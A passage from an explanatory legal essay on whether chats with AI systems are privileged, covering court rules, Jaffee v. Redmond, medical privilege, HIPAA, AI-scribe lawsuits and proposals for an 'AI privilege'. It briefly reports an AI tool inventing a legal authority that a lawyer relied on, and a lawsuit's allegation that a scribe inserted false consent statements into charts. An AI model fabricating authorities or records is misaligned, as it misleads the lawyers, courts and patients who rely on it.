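The Civil Justice Council, which advises on the civil courts, did not address the distinction between open and closed tools in its interim report, *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026). The report, from a group chaired by Birss, concentrated on whether lawyers should declare their use of AI. The group noted that searching documents with AI may lead to arguments over whether a party must reveal its prompts, the tests it ran to refine them and the sample documents it used, but it knew of no such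 dispute that had needed a court's intervention.

In its final report in October, the Council recommended that witnesses of fact declare that AI had not "generated or influenced" the substance of their statements. Experts would have to disclose enough about any AI that influenced their reports for the other side to test the evidence. Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use* reports that the group rejected a general duty on lawyers to name their tools. An expert's declaration could lead to a demand like Shell's for Oreskes's prompts. A witness's declaration should not by itself expose earlier drafts, which litigation privilege ordinarily covers.

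Even records from a law firm's own AI tool can end up in court, as the 2026 High Court case *Cork v. Smith* shows. A junior lawyer at Pinsent Masons had relied on a legal power that AI had invented. The court ordered the firm to explain, and the firm exhibited transcripts of the lawyer's exchanges with its AI tool, according to Haynes Boone. A firm in that position must take care to protect its client's privilege while it explains its own mistake.

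### Beyond England and the United States

Courts elsewhere have said little about AI and privilege. At the end of May 2026, Charlotin's database of rulings on access to AI records contained eight American decisions and *Munir*.

Australia has a relevant court rule, though not a privilege ruling. A practice note of the Supreme Court of New South Wales requires affidavits and witness statements to state that AI did not generate their content. It also bars lawyers from putting certain sensitive material, such as documents obtained by subpoena, into generative AI unless they are satisfied that the material will stay in a controlled environment, that the supplier must keep it confidential and that nobody will train a model on it. Like the American protective orders, the note protects other people's documents, but its conditions describe a "closed" tool much better than the tribunal did in *Munir*.

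## Jaffee v. Redmond: doctors, therapists and the case for a new privilege

People confide in chatbots about their health as well as their legal problems, and American law has separate privileges for what patients tell doctors and therapists. In the leading federal case, *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996), the U.S. Supreme Court recognized a privilege for psychotherapy. The Court's reasoning is also the best test of a newer proposal to give conversations with AI their own privilege.

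### A police officer's counseling sessions

On June 27, 1991, Mary Lu Redmond, a police officer in Hoffman Estates, Illinois, answered a call about a fight at an apartment complex. She shot and killed Ricky Allen, who she said was about to stab another man. Allen's relatives said he was unarmed. When his estate sued Redmond and the village in federal court, it learned that after the shooting she had attended about 50 counseling sessions with Karen Beyer, a licensed clinical social worker employed by the village. The estate wanted Beyer's notes to use in cross-examining Redmond. The judge ordered the two women to disclose what the notes contained, but neither complied. He told the jurors they could assume the notes were unfavorable, and they awarded the estate $545,000.

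An appeals court ordered a new trial, and the Supreme Court agreed that the notes were privileged. Rule 501 of the Federal Rules of Evidence leaves most privilege questions to the common law, which federal courts interpret "in the light of reason and experience." Judges can therefore recognize new privileges, though the Court has usually been reluctant to do so.

Justice John Paul Stevens thought a doctor could often treat a physical illness successfully with an examination and some tests, but a therapist needs a patient who will talk frankly about memories and fears. The "mere possibility of disclosure" might keep a patient from doing so. Good treatment also benefits the public. Stevens thought a privilege would deprive courts of little evidence, because without one, a patient who expected a lawsuit would not make damaging admissions to her therapist. He also relied on the fact that all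 50 states and the District of Columbia had enacted some form of psychotherapist privilege.

Stevens extended the privilege to licensed social workers because they provided much of the country's mental health treatment, often to people who could not afford a psychiatrist. The appeals court would have let a judge override the privilege whenever the need for evidence outweighed the patient's privacy. Stevens rejected this because patients need to know in advance whether a conversation is protected. He quoted *Upjohn*, which described an uncertain privilege as "little better than no privilege at all." But he added in a footnote that the privilege would have to give way in some situations, for example if only the therapist's disclosure could avert a serious threat of harm.

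Justice Antonin Scalia dissented. He wrote that the Court had ignored the "occasional injustice" the privilege would cause to people left unable to prove a valid claim or defense. He doubted that fear of litigation kept many patients from speaking frankly, since psychotherapy had thrived before the privilege existed and patients were unlikely to have paid to lie to their therapists.

### Why doctors depend on state law

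Federal courts generally recognize no privilege for what patients tell doctors other than psychotherapists. The Supreme Court noted in *Whalen v. Roe* (1977) that the common law never had one. In a federal prosecution, or a civil case about a federal claim, a patient usually cannot keep what she told her cardiologist out of evidence. The physician-patient privilege comes from state statutes, and under Rule 501 it applies in a federal civil case only where state law governs the claim.

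New York's statute, section 4504 of its Civil Practice Law and Rules, lists the professions it covers, including doctors, nurses and dentists. They may not disclose information they acquired while attending a patient if it was "necessary to enable him to act in that capacity." California's Evidence Code instead describes which outsiders may learn a secret without ending the privilege. Under section 992, the patient must communicate in a way that, "so far as the patient is aware," reveals the information only to people who are present to further her interest in the consultation, or who reasonably need it to pass it on or accomplish the purpose of the visit. A nurse, an interpreter or a laboratory could qualify. The wording is close to that of California's lawyer-client statute and more generous than the strict readings of *Kovel*.

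The exceptions vary widely. California's physician-patient privilege does not apply in criminal cases. Scalia listed similar exceptions in the social-worker statutes. Oklahoma protected "any information acquired from persons consulting the licensed social worker" in a professional capacity, but not information about violations of the law. South Carolina let a judge order disclosure for good cause if the patient's condition was reasonably at issue.

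Patients most often lose the privilege by making their own health part of a lawsuit. Someone who sues over a back injury cannot withhold records of earlier back trouble. Federal courts disagree about how far a claim for emotional distress waives the privilege for therapy records, and many protect a plaintiff who claims only ordinary distress. A treatise chapter, *Psychotherapist-Patient Privilege*, adds that a patient can also waive the privilege by telling a third party, by testifying about the sessions, or by failing to object when the therapist testifies. It also reports that some federal courts recognize an exception for dangerous patients, while others reason that a therapist's duty to warn a potential victim does not require her to testify in court.

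### What HIPAA does and does not protect

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) and its regulations govern how health-care providers, insurers and their contractors handle patients' information. They do not settle whether a conversation is privileged, though discussions of medical AI often treat HIPAA as if it did. A clinic can share records with a contractor that signs a business associate agreement, which limits what the contractor may do with the records and requires it to keep them secure. According to *From Algorithm to Exam Room*, an article in the New York State Bar Association's health law journal, training a commercial AI model is not necessarily a use that HIPAA allows. A clinic could ask patients to authorize the training, or let the contractor train only on data that no longer identifies them.

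HIPAA does not create a privilege, and its regulations expressly allow a provider to disclose records under a court order. In *Northwestern Memorial Hospital v. Ashcroft* (2004), the Seventh Circuit held that the regulations did not make Illinois's medical privilege apply in a federal lawsuit. The hospital still kept its abortion patients' records from the government, but only because the judges thought the harm of producing them outweighed their value as evidence, a comparison that a privilege would have made unnecessary.

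A business associate agreement can still help with a privilege claim by showing that the contractor promised secrecy and worked for the clinic, much as an enterprise contract does for a law firm's AI tool.

### The scribe, the therapist and the chatbot

Suppose a driver is sued in a California state court after a collision, and the other driver suspects she had been having dizzy spells. As the defendant, she has not made her health an issue. She described the dizziness to her doctor while an AI scribe recorded the visit, discussed her guilt about the crash with a therapist, and told a consumer chatbot about both.

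#### The clinic's AI scribe

An AI scribe is software that drafts notes of medical visits for the patient's record, usually on a vendor's servers. The driver has a good argument that her privilege survives. If she did not know about the scribe, she thought only her doctor was listening. If she did know, she can argue that the vendor was helping the doctor keep the records her treatment required. Doctors have long sent dictation to outside transcription services for the same purpose. Her position would be weaker if she had agreed to let the vendor use the recording to improve its products, because that does nothing for her treatment.

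Patients have begun suing over these tools, though for a different reason. In 2025, Jose Saucedo filed a proposed class action against Sharp HealthCare in San Diego (de Marco, 2025, *Lawsuit claims Sharp HealthCare secretly recorded exam room conversations without patient consent*). Saucedo says he learned from his medical notes that a scribe made by Abridge had recorded his July appointment. He alleges that Abridge's employees could review the audio, and that the software inserted false statements of consent into patients' charts. By the suit's estimate, Sharp may have recorded more than 100,000 patients.

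In April 2026, three patients sued two other California health systems, Sutter Health and MemorialCare, in federal court. Their law firm's *Class Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (Potter Handy, 2026) brings claims under California's ban on recording confidential conversations without everyone's consent, the state's medical confidentiality statute and the federal wiretap law, among others. It seeks $5,000 for each violation of the recording ban. The complaint does not claim privilege, and de Marco mentions no such claim in the Sharp case.

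The patients have little reason to raise privilege, since they are suing over the recordings themselves and do not say that anyone has tried to use them as evidence. But their allegations could matter if someone later does. If the driver's chart said she had consented, her opponent could cite that entry as proof that she voluntarily let an outsider hear her. If the entry was false, as Saucedo says his was, she would have to prove that her own medical record was wrong.

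More suits followed in November 2026. A class action in Pittsburgh accuses health-care providers of breaking Pennsylvania's wiretapping law (O'Brien, 2026, *Wiretapping class action targets AI in the doctor's office*). In Ohio, a parent accuses Dayton Children's Hospital of letting Abridge use recordings of children's appointments to improve its products (Van Alstin, *Children's hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model*). The hospital strongly disputes the allegations and says its tools comply with HIPAA. But complying with HIPAA is not a complete defense to such claims, according to the law firm Alston & Bird's analysis of the Sutter case.

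The American Medical Association's *Patients don’t have right to ambient AI recordings, court says* reports that a Washington State judge considered a scribe's exam-room audio an administrative aid, akin to handwritten notes, in a case where the patient wanted the recording. The comparison could help the driver argue that the vendor did only clerical work. But the ruling was not about privilege, and a clinic could not use the patient's own privilege to keep a recording from her.

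Clinics can avoid much of the trouble by asking patients before recording them. The California Telehealth Resource Center's *Ambient Listening AI Scribe Consent Guide* (2026) includes a script that tells the patient that recording is optional and that refusing will not affect her care. The guide also calls a signed business associate agreement with the vendor "critical." For privilege, the agreement probably matters more than the script, because a patient's consent to being recorded does not show that the vendor kept the recording secret.

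#### The therapist's consumer tool

If the driver's therapist pastes her session notes into a consumer chatbot and asks for a summary, she has probably breached her duty of confidentiality. If HIPAA covers her practice, she has probably violated it too, because consumer chatbots' terms do not normally include a business associate agreement.

The driver should nevertheless keep her privilege, because it belongs to her and she disclosed nothing. She is in a better position than a client whose defense lawyer uses a public chatbot, because it is much harder to argue that a patient gave her therapist implied authority to show the notes to a technology company. That could change if she had signed a form agreeing to her therapist's use of the tool.

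#### The patient's own chats

The driver's chats with the chatbot have the weakest claim to privilege. *Jaffee* protects confidential communications with "a licensed psychotherapist" in the course of diagnosis or treatment, and the state statutes also require a professional. The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI Privilege Code May Matter More Than Courts* states that, as a general rule, ordinary consumer chats get no evidentiary privilege.

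Federal courts have occasionally protected conversations with unlicensed counselors. In *Oleszko v. State Compensation Insurance Fund* (2001), the Ninth Circuit did so for counselors in an employee assistance program, because such programs help workers get treatment. But in *United States v. Schwensow* (1998), the Seventh Circuit refused to protect what a bank robber had told volunteers at an Alcoholics Anonymous office. A general-purpose chatbot is more like the volunteers, because it may comfort people and suggest where to find help but isn't part of a treatment program.

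The driver would have a better argument if her therapist had assigned the chats as an exercise between sessions, chosen a confidential service and read the results. The therapist would then be directing the chatbot's use in treatment, which resembles a lawyer's use of an accountant under *Kovel*. If the driver pasted her therapist's letter into a consumer chatbot on her own, she may have waived the privilege in the letter, just as a client may by pasting in her lawyer's email.

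### The proposal for an AI privilege

In June 2025, while OpenAI was resisting the order to keep deleted chats, its chief executive, Sam Altman, called for something like an "AI privilege," writing that talking to an AI should be like talking to a lawyer or a doctor. On a podcast the next month, he said that people, especially the young, were using ChatGPT as a therapist. His description of how people use chatbots was accurate, though he also had a business reason to call for a privilege, since it would have given OpenAI another argument against the newspapers' demands for its logs. The historian Nils Gilman made a fuller case in *The New York Times* that November, proposing a privilege for people who use AI to seek counsel or work through their emotions, with an exception for threats of harm.

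Arizona's legislature considered a broad version in 2026. The Arizona House of Representatives' *House Bill 2410* (2026) would have made a person's communication with an AI privileged if the same conversation with a human professional, such as a lawyer or doctor, would have entitled the person to privilege. The House passed it in February and sent it to the Senate, but the tracking service BillTrack50 (2026) lists it as dead on June 14. The bill would not have helped Heppner even if he had lived in Arizona, because under Rule 501 federal privilege law applies in a federal prosecution.

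The law professor Ira Robbins, whom Judge Rakoff cited in *Heppner* on the need for a trusting human relationship, opposes a new privilege in *Against an AI Privilege* (2025). He says recognized privileges also require a recipient with an enforceable duty of confidentiality, a protected purpose such as getting legal advice, and a public interest strong enough to justify losing the evidence. He thinks chatbots meet none of these requirements. Instead, he would have legislatures limit how long providers keep sensitive chats and what they do with them, and let judges supervise access in emergencies and serious cases.

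### Would people confide less without a privilege?

The case for a new privilege is weakest if people will speak just as freely without one. Robbins argues that "Users already disclose sensitive information to non-privileged services," so a privilege would add little. Scalia made nearly the same argument about therapy in his 1996 dissent. Stevens, writing for the majority, referred to studies in the briefs of therapists' professional associations but did not require proof of how many patients were holding back. A court that followed him could not reject an AI privilege merely because chatbots are popular.

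Chatbot users may also be frank because they do not know the risk, as the research cited in *Morgan* suggests. Stevens noted that ethical therapists must explain the limits of confidentiality at the start, whereas a chatbot user typically gets a long privacy policy. Some users may become more careful as they hear about cases like *Heppner*. *AI's privacy tipping point*, an opinion piece in *The Hill*, says the *Heppner* ruling should alarm anyone who has typed something personal into a chatbot. It would be more useful to know how much people hold back from a chatbot once they are told that a court can read their chats.

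Stevens's claim that courts would lose little evidence is harder for supporters to rely on. He assumed that patients would not make damaging admissions without a privilege, but chatbot users make them anyway, as Ryan Schaefer did when he asked ChatGPT about the damaged cars. If the law had treated Schaefer's question as a request for legal advice, a privilege could have kept out evidence that already existed. Courts might lose less evidence if users became more guarded, but for now they would lose more than Stevens accepted.

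#### People who cannot afford a therapist

The best argument for supporters of a new privilege comes from *Jaffee*'s passage on social workers. Stevens agreed with the appeals court that it made no sense to protect counseling from "costly psychotherapists" but not from the social workers whom poorer people could afford. Someone who cannot afford either may now talk to a chatbot, and will have less protection than a richer person with the same problems.

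Robbins accepts that this is unfair but thinks the answer is better access to care. He is right that *Jaffee* does not go as far as supporters of an AI privilege need. By 1996 every state regulated social workers, up from 12 in 1972, and Stevens limited the privilege to licensed ones. A legislature could take a similar approach by protecting sessions with an AI therapy service that a licensed clinician supervises and that must by law keep them confidential. That would protect some of the people Altman described without covering every intimate conversation with a general chatbot.

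#### Why Arizona's approach would be hard to apply

Asking whether a human professional's client would have had a privilege changes what privilege depends on. Scalia pointed out that the lawyer-client privilege depends on the lawyer's professional status, not on the subject of the advice. If courts called it a "legal advisor" privilege, he wrote, extending it to accountants would seem entirely natural. Arizona's bill would have made that kind of change for every profession at once.

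It would also have been hard for users to predict. Someone might ask a chatbot about a rash, a divorce and a tax return, and each question would require imagining the chatbot as a different professional. Judges can sort such chats afterwards, as Judge Dorfman did in *Tate Group*, but Stevens wanted patients to know before they spoke whether their words would be protected. A privilege limited to a specific kind of service would be easier to understand.

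Stevens also relied on agreement among the states, since every state had adopted some form of psychotherapist privilege before the Supreme Court recognized one. The states have not agreed on an AI privilege, and Arizona's bill failed. If many states enacted such a privilege, federal courts would have a much stronger reason to recognize it too.

#### Problems with Robbins's alternative

Robbins overstates some of his objections. He fears that people would "launder sensitive material" by running it through an AI system and then claiming privilege. But under current law, an existing document does not become privileged when a client sends it to a lawyer, and a statute could apply the same rule to AI. He also warns that AI output can be altered or invented. That justifies checking whether a transcript is genuine, but it does not show that an opponent should have access to a genuine one.

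Robbins's concern about accountability is more serious. If users had held a privilege in their chats, OpenAI could have cited it against the demand for 20 million conversations, and the publishers might have found it harder to learn how ChatGPT used their work. A statute could reduce this problem by allowing access to samples with names removed, but the exception would have to be explicit.

Robbins's own proposal would protect users better than a privilege in one respect, because a privilege limits what a court can compel but does not by itself stop a provider from training on a chat or keeping it for years. However, he would let a judge order disclosure in serious cases. That is close to the balancing test Stevens rejected in *Jaffee*, because a person afraid of a lawsuit could not know in advance how the judge would rule. Limits on retention would give that person more certainty.

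The International Center for Law & Economics suggests relying partly on technology. Some systems isolate data while processing it, so the provider never sees the readable text and generally cannot be forced to produce it. The Center acknowledges that copies can remain on the user's device. This is a large gap, because many chats have reached court from users' devices.
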